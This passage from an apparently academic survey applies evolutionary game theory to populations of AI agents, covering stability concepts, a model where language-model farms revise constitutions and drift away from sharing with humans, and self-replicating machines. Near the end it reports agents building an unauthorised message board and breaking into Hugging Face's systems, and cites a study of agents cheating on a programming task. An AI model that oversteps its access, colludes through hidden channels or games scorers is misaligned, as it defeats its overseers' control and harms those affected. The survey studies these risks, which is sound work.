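García and van Veelen also simulated how often populations leave equilibria through indirect invasions. Their strategies are small programs with any number of internal states, and random mutations add, delete or rewire states. The populations cycle between cooperation and defection. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80% of the moves out of equilibria when the population exceeded 500, and for up to 100% at 1,000. García and van Veelen conclude that more sophisticated strategies would not end the cycles, because the theory already covers every deterministic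 strategy. Average cooperation depends more on which variants arise, and how often, than on how sophisticated the strategies are. This suggests that how developers revise AI agents could matter more than how capable the agents are.

Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025) proved in *Repeated games with partner choice* that indirect invasions remain possible even when agents can leave bad partners. Agents that have lost the ability to punish by defecting or leaving can still spread by drift, and a strategy that exploits them can then invade. The option to leave also rules out equilibria in which everyone cooperates from the first round, because an agent could then defect, leave and do the same to the next partner.

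Still, average cooperation in their simulations was 42% higher with the option to leave. This is partly because bad equilibria are also open to indirect invasion. In a population of defectors, a strategy that defects and then leaves is a neutral variant. Once it has spread, a newcomer can take over by defecting once, staying, and then cooperating with partners that also stay. A designer may therefore do better to compare the time a population spends in safe and unsafe states than to insist on a safe state that it never leaves. The 42% figure depends on the range of games simulated, so it is not a general estimate.

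*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) gives one of two ways to get an ESS back. It shows that a pure strategy can be an ESS if players always have some chance of making a mistake. The strategy must be the best response to itself after every possible history. Mistakes give agents occasions to punish, so a variant that has lost the ability to punish no longer does as well as the original. Unfortunately, unconditional defection passes this test, as does a modified tit-for-tat.

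The other way is to limit which strategies can appear. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a stable cooperative equilibrium but attributes the stability partly to its restricted set of strategies. A developer who controls every agent's code might be able to enforce such a restriction, but no one can in an open market.

### The difficulty of checking

Checking whether a strategy is an ESS can be hard even with a complete payoff table. If the strategy is strict, the check takes only one comparison for each alternative action. But if several actions tie with it, an invader could mix them in any proportions, and the tie-break condition has to hold for every mixture.

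Conitzer describes the resulting problem as coNP-hard. A single successful invader proves that a strategy is not an ESS, but no comparably short proof is known that no invader exists. No algorithm can settle every case in time polynomial in the size of the game unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. *On the computational complexity of evolution* (Avramopoulos, 2015) proves that the problem is just as hard in symmetric coordination games, where the two players always receive the same payoff. In those games a strategy is an ESS exactly when it is asymptotically stable under the replicator dynamics, so checking for asymptotic stability is no easier.

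Deciding whether a game has any ESS is harder still. Conitzer proved that this problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᴾ, whose problems have the form "is there an x such that, for every y, some condition holds?" Here x is the candidate strategy and y is the invader. Conitzer finds it ironic that the ESS, often taken to describe the outcome of a simple process, is computationally harder than Nash equilibrium. *Computational Complexity of Multi-Player Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Blanc and Hansen, 2022) shows that, for games with more than two players, checking whether a given strategy is an ESS is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial conditions holds for all real numbers.

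These results concern the worst case, and Conitzer notes that games met in practice may have structure that makes them easier. For AI agents, the size of the payoff table is probably the more immediate obstacle. Axelrod once simulated strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that remember only the last three rounds, and there are 2⁷⁰ of these, about a billion trillion. Nobody can list the strategies available to a language model. García and van Veelen avoid this problem for Nash equilibrium with an algorithm that computes the best response to a given program without checking every rival. But the algorithm finds only strategies that do better than the given program, and a tie-break test also requires those that do equally well.

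### Whether a population gets there

An ESS can be stable even if few populations reach it. Huttegger and Zollman mainly criticise biologists for often treating evidence that a behaviour is stable as evidence that it would evolve. They illustrate this with the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised to study honest signals. A child is either needy or healthy and can beg, which lowers its fitness. The parent sees only whether the child begs and decides whether to give up a resource.

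When parent and child have partly conflicting interests and begging is costly enough, the game has exactly one ESS, in which only needy children beg and the parent gives only to those that do. But when Huttegger and Zollman simulated the replicator dynamics, fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached this ESS in some cases. Populations were more likely to end in equilibria where no child begs and the parent learns nothing. These equilibria are not evolutionarily stable because, when nobody begs, strategies that differ only in the parent's response to begging do equally well. An analyst who relied on the ESS test would therefore miss them and predict honest begging.

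A game with a single ESS can thus be as misleading as one with several. Maynard Smith warned that when a game has no ESS or more than one, analysts need to study how the population changes. This warning applies to the fine game with a fine between 0 and 1, where both Safe and Unsafe are evolutionarily stable, but not to the Sir Philip Sidney game, which has only one ESS.

The usual reply is that the test works without a detailed model of learning. Huttegger and Zollman call this "dynamics agnosticism" and consider it the method's main attraction. It matters for AI agents because their behaviour may change through retraining, copying or users switching models, often in proportions that no designer knows. Zusai (2020) gives the reply some mathematical support in *Gains in evolutionary dynamics*. He proves that, for a standard form of static stability closely related to ESS, populations return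 to equilibrium under any rule in which agents switch to the best option available to them, after allowing for switching costs and options they can't see.

Zusai's result does not cover imitation, however, because imitating agents copy common strategies partly because they are common, which can work against the effect of payoffs. The earlier theorem holds for the replicator dynamics, which are a form of imitation, but the guarantee can fail for other imitative rules. *The Limits of ESS Methodology* extends the guarantee to every rule under which strategies with higher payoffs have higher proportional growth rates, but Zusai discusses counterexamples showing that this is too broad.

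Even where the guarantee holds, it covers only populations that start near the ESS and undergo one small disturbance. It does not cover cases where new variants keep arriving or an update changes a large share of agents at once. Huttegger and Zollman still regard the test as an indispensable first step, to be followed by a model of the dynamics.

The second step is easy in the fine game because there are only two behaviours. Any rule that steadily increases the share of the behaviour with the higher payoff, without overshooting, gives all-Safe the same basin, which is every population with a safe share above 1 − f. With three or more behaviours, the basin can depend on how agents learn, so the payoff table alone no longer determines how large a disturbance safe behaviour can survive.

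## Repeated random change in finite populations: stochastic stability

With a fine of 0.1, an all-Safe population recovers from any single invasion smaller than 10%. But if agents keep changing at random, eventually enough of them will change in the same period to cross that threshold. Another coincidence can bring the population back, so its long-run behavior depends on how often each crossing happens. The replicator equation leaves out these coincidences because it describes a population so large that chance averages out.

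### The long-run distribution

Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, and H. Peyton Young, in separate work the same year, studied finite populations in which random changes never stop. In their models, agents follow some rule for adjusting to one another, but with a small probability ε an agent does something else, which economists call a mutation. For an AI agent, a mutation could be a faulty update, a misread instruction or a deliberate experiment.

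Since mutations can take the population from any state to any other, it never settles permanently. But the fraction of time it spends in each state converges to a value that doesn't depend on where it started, and these values form the long-run distribution. A state is stochastically stable if its value in this distribution approaches a positive number as ε goes to zero with the population size held fixed.

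To apply this to the fine game, take 100 agents. In each period, every agent chooses the action that would have done best against the other 99 in the previous period, except that with probability ε it chooses the other action.

### Counting mutations

At a fine of 0.1, Safe is the better choice if at least 90 of the other 99 agents are Safe. Suppose everyone is Safe and nine agents mutate to Unsafe in the same period. Each remaining Safe agent still has 90 Safe partners, so the whole population is Safe again in the next period. If ten agents mutate, each remaining Safe agent has only 89 Safe partners, and the population then moves to all-Unsafe. About 90 agents would have to mutate at once to return it to all-Safe.

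Ten given agents all mutate in the same period with probability ε¹⁰, and 90 given agents do so with probability ε⁹⁰. Write a for the probability of leaving all-Safe in a given period and b for the probability of leaving all-Unsafe. Over a long time the population must leave each state equally often, so

(share of time in all-Safe) × a = (share of time in all-Unsafe) × b.

The population therefore spends a/b ≈ 1/ε⁸⁰ times as long in all-Unsafe as in all-Safe. With a mutation rate of 1%, this ratio is about 10¹⁶⁰ to 1, and it grows without limit as ε goes to zero. All-Unsafe is therefore the only stochastically stable state, although Safe is an ESS.

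The table gives the approximate number of simultaneous mutations for other fines, and the expected wait at a mutation rate of 1%.

| Fine | Mutations to leave all-Safe | Mutations to leave all-Unsafe | Stochastically stable state | Periods before leaving all-Safe | Periods before leaving all-Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 90 | all-Unsafe | 13 million | over 10¹⁶⁰ |
| 0.3 | 30 | 70 | all-Unsafe | about 10³⁵ | over 10¹¹⁰ |
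| 0.6 | 60 | 40 | all-Safe | over 10⁹⁰ | about 10⁵² |
| 0.9 | 90 | 10 | all-Safe | over 10¹⁶⁰ | 13 million |

Games with a larger number of stable states need a more general way of counting mutations. Weidenholzer (2010), in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, describes one developed by the economist Glenn Ellison. The radius of a state is the smallest number of mutations that can take the population out of its basin of attraction. The coradius is the number of mutations needed to reach the state from the starting point that requires the most. If the radius is larger than the coradius, the state is stochastically stable.

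Ellison's method also accounts for paths that pass through intermediate stable states. If the population can settle in such a state, the mutations before and after it need not happen together, so the full transition is much faster. An unsafe behaviour that agents can reach through a series of small, stable compromises is therefore more likely to appear than one that requires a single large jump.

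### Risk dominance

In games with two actions, a shortcut is to check which action is risk dominant, meaning that it is the best response to a partner equally likely to take either action. Against such a partner, Safe earns 1 on average and Unsafe earns 1.5 − f, so Safe is risk dominant when the fine f exceeds 1/2.

If an action is risk dominant, fewer than half the agents must mutate for the population to reach the state where everyone takes it, and more than half must mutate for the population to leave. In a large enough population, that state is therefore the stochastically stable one. It may not be the better state, since at a fine of 0.3, Unsafe is risk dominant even though every agent would earn more in all-Safe. With more than two actions, the same argument works for an action that is the only best response whenever at least half the population takes it, but many games have no such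 action.

This result assumes that agents choose best responses. Weidenholzer reports that when agents are paired at random and imitate successful ones, populations end up in the equilibrium with the higher payoffs instead. In the fine game, suppose the operator of 100 agents gives every agent the instructions of whichever one earned most in the last period. In an all-Unsafe population, two agents that mutate to Safe and happen to be paired earn 2 each, more than anyone else, so everyone copies them. In an all-Safe population, an Unsafe mutant earns only 2 − f, so everyone keeps copying Safe unless mutations break up all 50 Safe pairs, which takes at least 50 mutations. Under this rule, any positive fine makes all-Safe the stochastically stable state, whereas the fine must exceed 1/2 when agents choose best responses.

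### Waiting times

The main objection to stochastic stability is that a population may take too long to reach the stochastically stable state. In the model with best responses and a fine of 0.3, all-Unsafe is stochastically stable, but a population that starts all-Safe stays there for about 10³⁵ periods. At a fine of 0.6, all-Safe is stochastically stable, but a population that starts all-Unsafe needs about 10⁵² periods to get there. The wait also grows very quickly with population size. At a fine of 0.1, it rises from 13 million periods with 100 agents to about 10⁶⁴ with 1,000.

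*Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about evolutionary models generally: even if an equilibrium attracts a population, convergence may be too slow for observers to find the population near it.

One reply is that AI agents can go through many periods quickly. Thirteen million periods take about 36,000 years if agents adjust once a day, but about 25 years if they adjust once a minute. But speed helps only in such borderline cases. At a million periods per second, 10³⁵ periods would still take more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe.

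The mutation rate makes a bigger difference. At a fine of 0.1, raising the mutation rate from 1% to 5% cuts the expected time before an all-Safe population collapses from 13 million periods to about 35 periods. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) shows that convergence can be fast even in a large, fully mixed population if the noise is fairly small but not extremely small. Letting the mutation rate ε go to zero therefore makes the prediction sharp, but it also makes the population take longer to reach the predicted equilibrium.

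A second reply is that play can depend on who meets whom. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that history largely determines play in large populations where everyone can meet everyone, but that evolutionary forces may determine play when players meet only a few neighbours.

Suppose the 100 agents stand in a ring and each interacts only with its two neighbours. At a fine of 0.6, an agent with one Safe and one Unsafe neighbour averages 1 if it checks and 0.9 if it skips. Two adjacent Safe agents therefore stay Safe, and the agents on either side of them become Safe in the next period. Without further mutations, the whole ring becomes Safe in 49 periods. At a mutation rate of 1%, two neighbours mutate together about once every 100 periods, so an all-Unsafe ring can become Safe within a few hundred periods instead of 10⁵².

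But at a fine of 0.3, the same process favours Unsafe. An agent with one neighbour of each kind now averages 1.2 from skipping and 1 from checking, so if two adjacent agents in an entirely Safe ring switch to Unsafe, the rest can follow. A fine below 1/2 may be enough in a large, well-mixed population that starts safe, but it is dangerous when agents deal with a few fixed partners.

Shared models can shorten the wait too. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (Newton, 2008) extends the theory to players that deviate in groups, and copies of one AI model may do so without intending to cooperate. Suppose ten models each run ten of the 100 agents, and any agent can meet any other. Each model has a 1% chance of mutating in each period, and a mutation changes all ten of its copies. At a fine of 0.1, one mutated model is enough to move the population away from all-Safe, which happens about once every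 ten periods. At a fine of 0.3, three models must mutate in the same period. That takes about 8,800 periods on average, compared with 10³⁵ when agents mutate independently.

A collapse of this kind gives little warning. When mutations are independent, about one agent in 100 is Unsafe in a typical period, and this share does not trend upward before the period in which ten mutate together. *The Evolution of Social Norms* (Young, 2015) describes a similar pattern in human societies, where norms persist for a long time and then change suddenly. Foot binding was the norm in China for many centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

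### Which mutations are likely

So far every agent has mutated at the same rate in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that the prediction depends on this assumption. If mutation rates can differ between states in any way as they go to zero, then adding mutations rules out none of the long-run outcomes that are possible without them.

At a fine of 0.4, for example, it takes about 40 mutations to leave all-Safe and 60 to leave all-Unsafe, so all-Unsafe is stochastically stable. Suppose instead that agents experiment less when things are going well, with probability ε² in all-Safe and ε in all-Unsafe. The probability of leaving is then on the order of ε⁸⁰ for all-Safe and ε⁶⁰ for all-Unsafe, so all-Safe becomes stochastically stable. Bergin and Lipman analyze a game with the same proportions and find that, in a large population, any exponent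 above 3/2 reverses the prediction.

They also show that the original prediction survives if the mutation rate in one state is a fixed multiple of the rate in the other, because the multiple stops mattering as both rates go to zero. But real agents mutate at positive rates, and then a tenfold difference can cancel the advantage of the risk-dominant state. With a rate of 1% in all-Unsafe and 0.1% in all-Safe, the two transitions at a fine of 0.4 are about equally likely, since 0.001⁴⁰ and 0.01⁶⁰ are both 10⁻¹²⁰.

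Mutations might also be rarer when they reduce an agent's payoff more. Young describes a standard model of this, the logit rule, in which an agent chooses an action x with probability proportional to e^(βU(x)), where U(x) is the action's expected payoff and β measures how strongly the agent responds to payoffs. In the fine game, an agent that switches alone loses f in all-Safe and 1 − f in all-Unsafe. With a fine of 0.1 and β at 20, an agent mutates with probability 12% in all-Safe but only about one in 66 million in all-Unsafe, so all-Safe would collapse almost at once. Like the standard model with equal mutation rates, the logit rule favours the risk-dominant state, at least in two-action games.

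The mutations of AI agents may also be biased in one direction. In a simulation in *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026), language-model agents revise their own written principles to improve their results, and repeated revisions gradually weaken the principles that favour humans. If similar pressure made agents drop a check more readily than they adopted one, a fine above 1/2 might not be enough to keep the population in all-Safe most of the time. Suppose the fine is 0.6, Safe agents mutate at a rate of 1%, and Unsafe agents mutate at 0.01%. Leaving all-Safe takes 60 mutations at the higher rate, which has a probability of the order of 10⁻¹²⁰. Leaving all-Unsafe takes only 40, but at the lower rate, so its probability is of the order of 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The population would therefore spend nearly all its time in all-Unsafe.

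The prediction can also change if agents can mutate to an action that the designer left out. Weidenholzer presents Kim and Wong's argument that adding a single action can reverse the result, even if that action is always worse for the agent taking it than every alternative. For example, a faulty agent might send out malicious files, at great loss to itself. A partner loses 120 if it opens the files to check them and 60 if it doesn't. At a fine of 0.6, one such agent among 100 makes skipping the check the better choice for all the others, so the switch to skipping takes one mutation instead of about 60.

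Local interaction protects against some of these problems. On a ring, a risk-dominant action can spread from a small cluster of fixed size, while the number of mutations needed to dislodge it grows with the population. Weidenholzer credits Lee, Szeidl and Valentinyi with showing that, in a large enough population, the prediction is essentially independent of how mutations arise. Weidenholzer also reports a similar result for added actions. This protection helps a designer only if safe behaviour is risk dominant.

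A designer who can't raise the fine that far can still try to make mutations rarer, for instance by testing updates before release. At a fine of 0.1, cutting the mutation rate from 1% to 0.5% lengthens the expected life of an all-Safe population of 100 from 13 million periods to about 9 billion. Releasing updates to a few agents at a time would also help, because it prevents a single fault from changing many agents at once.

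## A worked design problem: constitutions that keep agents sharing with humans

In the fine game, an outside designer fines agents for unsafe behaviour. A designer who expects to lose that power could instead give the agents starting principles that make them penalise one another. Chassang, an economist at Princeton, studies this idea in a model economy where AI agents make every production decision and humans choose only the agents' starting principles. The goal is for the agents to keep giving humans part of the output. This is harder to sustain than checking in the fine game, because agents earn more when they all check than when they all skip, but gain nothing when they all share with humans.

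### The farming game

Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops. In each round, every barley farm meets a random hops farm. If both agree to trade, each gets beer; otherwise neither does. Each farm then sends a share s of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms die, and the survivors win the vacant places with probability proportional to their investment. A new farm inherits the principles of the farm that won its place.

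If every farm trades with every other, a farm that shares half its beer wins half as many new farms as one that keeps everything. When 40% of farms die each round, selfish farms grow from 1% of the population to a majority in about 15 rounds.

A farm's principles make up its constitution. For the theorems, Chassang reduces each constitution to a type, which determines how much a farm shares and which partners it turns down. Farms can see a partner's type before they trade, and they can punish a partner only by refusing to trade. A selfish farm shares nothing and trades with anyone. The table describes the other types.

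| Type | Shares with humans | Refuses to trade with |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | Always | Nobody |
| Enforcer | Always | Farms that don't share |
| Norm enforcer | Always | Farms that don't share, or whose trading rules are weaker than its own |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | Only when its type is common | Every other type, but only when its own type is common |

### Why a finite list of rules unravels

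A lone selfish farm among enforcers finds no partners and cannot expand. But an enforcer that stops screening its partners becomes an altruist and loses nothing, because the others check only whether it shares. Drift towards altruism then lets selfish farms invade, just as drift towards unconditional cooperation lets defectors invade tit-for-tat. A rare selfish farm trades only with altruists but keeps all its beer, while the sharing farms trade almost every time and keep 1 − s. Selfish farms therefore spread once the fraction of altruists exceeds 1 − s, which is half the population when s is 0.5.

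A designer could add a rule against trading with farms that don't screen. A farm would then lose its partners if it dropped the original screening rule, but not if it dropped the new one. Chassang proves that the same problem arises with any finite list of rules. A farm that drops the highest rule in use remains acceptable to every partner that accepted it before, and it may accept more partners itself. Farms that drop the rule therefore cannot become less common relative to farms that keep it, so the population does not return to its original mix. Once the highest rule has disappeared, farms can drop the next one down without losing partners.

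### A rule that covers itself

Norm enforcers avoid this by refusing any farm whose rules are weaker than their own, including a farm that lacks this very rule. No rule is then free to drop. A rare variant can trade only with others of its kind, so if it makes up a share x of the population, it earns at most x. A norm enforcer earns (1 − s)(1 − x), which is more as long as

x < (1 − s)/(2 − s).

When s is 0.5, the right-hand side is one third, so a population of norm enforcers recovers from any single variant that makes up less than a third of the farms. Chassang calls such a population evolutionarily stable, but defines the term by recovery under the replicator dynamics instead of by the two payoff conditions for an ESS.

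An all-selfish population is also stable. A farm that shares in such a population expands at most 1 − s times as fast as the others, and a farm that refuses selfish partners gets no beer. So the outcome depends on the starting point, as it does in the fine game with a fine between 0 and 1. Norm enforcers need to make up more than two thirds of the population at the start, the same threshold that a fine of one third sets for Safe.

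### Norm enforcers in a finite population

To find the long-run distribution, Chassang lets one farm at a time die and follows a single mutant until its type has either taken over or disappeared. If k of the N farms are selfish, then

(chance that k falls by one) / (chance that k rises by one) = (1 − s)(N − k)/k.

The product of these ratios for every k from 1 to N − 1 is (1 − s)^(N−1), because the factors (N − k)/k cancel. With ten farms, for example, those factors run from 9/1 and 8/2 to 2/8 and 1/9, and their product is 1. A lone norm enforcer's chance of taking over a selfish population is therefore (1 − s)^(N−1) times a lone selfish farm's chance of taking over a population of norm enforcers, so the selfish takeover is easier.

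If mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, the long-run share of norm enforcers is therefore

(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)],

which is always below (1 − s)^(N−1). With ten farms that share half their beer, it is about 0.2%. With 100 farms that share only 5%, it is still just 0.6%. Norm enforcement resists every small invasion, but it is not stochastically stable.

With 100 farms and s = 0.5, a single selfish mutant takes over a population of norm enforcers with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. So although the theorem shows a weakness in norm enforcement, it gives no reason to expect a quick collapse when mutations are rare.

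### Pragmatic enforcement

Norm enforcers fare badly as a minority because they give away beer and turn down most available partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers do neither until they are common. They trade with everyone while their fraction of the population, p, is below a threshold p₁, and only with their own type above it. They share nothing until p reaches a second threshold p₂, then increase their sharing steadily until it reaches s at a third threshold p₃.

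Chassang proves that this type is stochastically stable against selfish farms if

p₂ ≥ p₁ ≥ 1/2 and p₂ ≥ 1/(2 − s).

The second expression is the tipping point for ordinary norm enforcers, which is two thirds when s is 0.5. So pragmatic farms start to share only when they can share and still expand at least as fast as selfish farms. Selfish farms have no advantage in any mix.

As mutations become rare, the population spends at least half its time in the all-pragmatic state, and can spend much more. The table compares the two types in a population of ten with s = 0.5, using the thresholds from Chassang's numerical examples (0.5, 0.85 and 0.95).

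| | Norm enforcers | Pragmatic norm enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one selfish mutant takes over from them | 1 in 38 | 1 in 665 |
| Chance that one of them takes over a selfish population | 1 in 19,683 | 1 in 7 |
| Long-run share of time in which all farms are of this type | 0.2% | 99% |

Chassang also calculated what happens when altruists can appear as a third type, in a population of 30 with 12 farms dying at a time. At a mutation rate of 0.1%, non-selfish types make up 99.2% of the population in the long run if the enforcers are pragmatic, and about 0.5% if they are not. At a mutation rate of 10%, the shares are about 66% and 34%, respectively.

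While pragmatic farms are a minority, they send nothing to humans, so they behave the same as selfish farms and differ only in the text of their constitutions. Chassang defends this by arguing that a principle that puts agents at a disadvantage may last longer if they can suspend it in bad conditions, because competition eliminates agents that follow it unconditionally. But an outside observer could not easily tell whether a farm had suspended its commitment or abandoned it.

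### The simulation with language models

Chassang then replaced the types with written constitutions and had OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna make every farm's decisions. Each run had 100 farms and lasted 100 rounds, with 40 farms dying in each round. All the farms in a run started with the same constitution, and Chassang repeated the experiment with ten random seeds.

The altruist constitution told farms to return at least 50% of their beer to humans and to avoid rotten seeds. The enforcer constitution added a rule to reject partners that did not commit to returning at least 40%. The norm-enforcer constitution also told farms to reject partners that were not selective about their own partners, "including a rule like this one". Pragmatic farms returned 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if farms had returned more than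 40% on average in the previous round. Otherwise, they accepted any partner that returned something.

The constitution was also a farm's only memory. Seeds of different colours gave different yields, and farms recorded what they learned in the same short list of principles that held their commitments to humans, revising it after every round. Each round, a farm also had a 25% chance of having one principle written from scratch, based only on that round's results. No one instructed the farms to abandon humans, but notes about seeds and growth could displace the commitment to share.

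The last column below is the beer sent to humans divided by its share of the total.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,100 |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,800 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,000 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,100 |

Norm enforcers shared a larger fraction than enforcers, but they also rejected more trades. Total production was about 18% lower, so humans received hardly any more beer. Pragmatic enforcement gave humans about 25% more beer than norm enforcement did, with roughly the same total production.

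The advantage of pragmatic enforcement persisted when Chassang changed the model. With Qwen3-8B, a small open-weights model, the four shares were 16.9%, 25.2%, 27.1% and 34.4%. The ranking of the two unconditional enforcers is less certain. In single runs with the older gpt-5-mini, norm enforcers beat enforcers by 30.2% to 22.1% under one method of choosing which principle to rewrite, and lost by 26.0% to 28.5% under another.

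### Drift in one direction

The simulation results broadly match the theory's ranking. Altruism eroded fastest, refusing to trade with selfish farms slowed the decline, and pragmatic enforcement did best. But sharing still fell over time under every constitution, including the one that was stochastically stable in the theory.

Chassang's theorems assume that a farm is as likely to regain a lost principle as to lose it. Chassang calls this optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken or forget a principle than to rediscover it exactly. In each round, about 25 of the 100 farms had a principle written from scratch, so mutations were also far from rare.

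A simple calculation shows how little one-way drift it takes to undo norm enforcement. Suppose the population is large, s is 0.5, and 40% of farms die in each round. If selfish farms are a share x of the population, they win a share

q = x² / [x² + 0.5(1 − x)²]

of the vacancies, and their share becomes y = 0.6x + 0.4q. Now let a fraction m of the remaining norm enforcers lose the norm for good, which raises the selfish share to y + m(1 − y). If m is below about 4.3%, the population settles with a selfish minority of less than a fifth. Above 4.3%, it has no resting point short of all-selfish. At the simulation's rewriting rate, it would be enough for one rewrite in five to destroy the norm.

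In the same calculation, pragmatic farms with Chassang's thresholds keep their majority until m reaches about 7.6%, but they stop sharing at 5.3%. When m is 4%, they send humans only 19% of their beer, while norm enforcers still send 50%. So being pragmatic helps a type survive heavy drift, but it can leave humans with less under moderate drift. The written constitution in the simulation prevented some of this loss by keeping its target at or above 30%.

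The theory also wrongly predicted that farms would become purely selfish. In the gpt-5-mini runs, farms drifted towards sharing 10% to 20%, and many late constitutions still mentioned humans. Chassang suggests that models may reintroduce some concern for humans on their own, because their training data contain discussions of business ethics and charitable giving.

### Judging a partner's constitution

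Enforcement works only if farms can recognise a weaker constitution. A completely selfish farm that passes as a norm enforcer with probability h earns h in a population of norm enforcers, which themselves earn 1 − s. With s at 0.5, norm enforcers need to catch only half of these selfish farms. But they may not notice a farm that shares 49% instead of 50%. Such a farm invests 2% more, so it spreads unless others refuse it in about 2% of meetings.

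*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how serious this problem can be. In its model of a market economy, machines produce both consumer goods and copies of themselves, while humans control the electricity and can unplug any machine. Each machine's software sets h, the number of copies the machine makes before it produces anything for consumers. In an efficient economy, h is 1, so each machine only replaces itself.

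If buyers can read the machines' software perfectly, the efficient economy can be stable. The price of a machine that makes extra copies can fall to zero, and firms then have no reason to give it the electricity it needs to multiply. If buyers can't tell machines apart, one that makes extra copies gets as much electricity as the rest and spreads. The only stable outcome is then that machines make only machines and humans consume nothing.

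Most real cases lie between these extremes. Ely and Szentes therefore let buyers see the number of copies plus some random noise between −a and a. A normal machine never gives a reading above 1 + a, so a higher reading exposes a mutant. Suppose buyers destroy all the copies whenever that happens. The mutant still leaves an average of at least

h × G(1 + a − h)

copies, where G(z) is the probability that the noise is no greater than z. If h is only slightly above 1, this product is greater than 1, because the gain from extra copies outweighs the small risk of exposure.

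For example, suppose the noise lies between −0.1 and 0.1, with its probability density falling linearly from a peak at zero to nothing at the ends. A machine that makes 1% more copies is detected only 0.5% of the time, so it spreads. One that makes 5% more is detected 12.5% of the time and dies out. Ely and Szentes prove that any noise in the readings, however small, lets small departures destabilise the efficient economy. The only stable outcome is again the one that leaves humans nothing.

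The proof depends on noise values becoming gradually rarer towards the limits of their range. If the noise were spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, buyers would detect the machine with 1% more copies in 5% of cases, and it would lose out. Such sharp limits may be hard to arrange for measurements of AI behaviour, but a designer could try to create them with exact, automatic checks on a few quantities.

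Chassang's types share either the full amount or nothing, so small departures never arise in the theorems about unconditional enforcers. They arise in the simulation because, under the starting constitutions, farms ask for 50% but reject only partners that promise less than 40%. A farm that lowers its promise to 40% therefore keeps all its partners and invests 20% more. If enough farms do this, the average falls to the level at which pragmatic farms relax their restrictions.

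Chassang acknowledges that a published constitution may also have little influence on what an agent does, and that checking decisions against the text could require firms to reveal trade secrets. Chassang still thinks that requiring agents to post their broad principles would be a useful first step, since people often judge the morality of others without access to their thoughts. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a reason for caution: developers who choose which models to build on by their results in alignment tests also favour models that merely appear aligned.

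Hiding constitutions would remove the basis for enforcement. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) proves that, when agents can almost never see one another's preferences, an outcome in which each agent plays a fixed action is stable only if it is a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs. Sharing with humans is not such an equilibrium in the farming game, because a farm whose partners can't see its principles always expands faster by keeping its beer.

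### Dependence on partners and on humans

Refusing to trade is a punishment only if farms need one another. Chassang accepts that enforcement by the population cannot work if production becomes concentrated in a few integrated operations. A farm that grew both barley and hops could ignore every norm enforcer. If a few companies supplied most of the underlying models, the effect would not necessarily be the same, since many separate agents with different principles can run on one model.

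Dependence on humans could have a similar effect. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model AI lineages whose members share weights and infrastructure, and so can all fail at once. If humans first restore the systems that have helped them, helping humans works like insurance. It slows a lineage's growth in normal times but speeds its recovery after a failure, and selection can favour lineages that help to some extent. The benefit has to return to the lineage that helped, because if every lineage benefits equally from a prosperous human population, those that contribute nothing grow faster.

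This protection disappears if humans are poor at identifying the helpful systems, or if AI systems become able to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao also find that sharing established through human control can erode once that control ends. Chassang's farms lack such control from the start.

*The Selfish Machine* questions whether selection has to work against humans. It argues that people choose which AI systems to keep, so even in a ruthless market they can select for docility and obedience, as breeders do with domestic animals. Ely and Szentes' result partly answers this argument. The buyers in their model also choose which machines to run, but they fail because they can't see small differences between machines. Both sides agree that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous, and Chassang's model describes that case.

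### Ideas that spread without the agents

In the farming game, a principle spreads mainly because the farm that holds it expands. Refusing to trade therefore slows both a farm's growth and the spread of its principles. But agents that communicate can adopt one another's ideas directly.

A case from July 2026 suggests how this could happen. During internal tests at OpenAI, agents turned a file-sharing system into an unauthorised message board, and some of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, investigators counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the board. About 700 of the agents gradually joined the intrusion. Chassang reads the incident as selection among ideas, in which some ideas spread to more agents than others without any agent having to reproduce.

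The incident alone doesn't show how much of the conduct came from the board. The agents faced similar tasks, and the investigators found that the most common reason for joining was curiosity about how an automated scorer worked, which many of the agents may have had anyway. A controlled experiment in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) shows how easily one can mistake a common cause for contagion. Only 7% of agents cheated on a programming task when they worked alone, compared with 33% in the first round of teamwork. But the teams' shared record was still empty in that round. The researcher traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, and 30 of 68 agents working alone also cheated when given that sentence.

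If ideas do pass between agents, refusing to trade gives much less protection. Suppose norm enforcers shut out every selfish farm and 40% of farms die each round. The selfish group then shrinks to 60% of its size each round. But if each selfish farm also persuades an average of b others per round, the group changes by a factor of 0.6(1 + b), so it grows whenever b is greater than two thirds. The norm would then have to forbid reading selfish agents' messages as well as trading with them, or the designer would have to control the channels through which agents communicate.

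## Robustness to mistakes and faults: trembling-hand perfection and its limits

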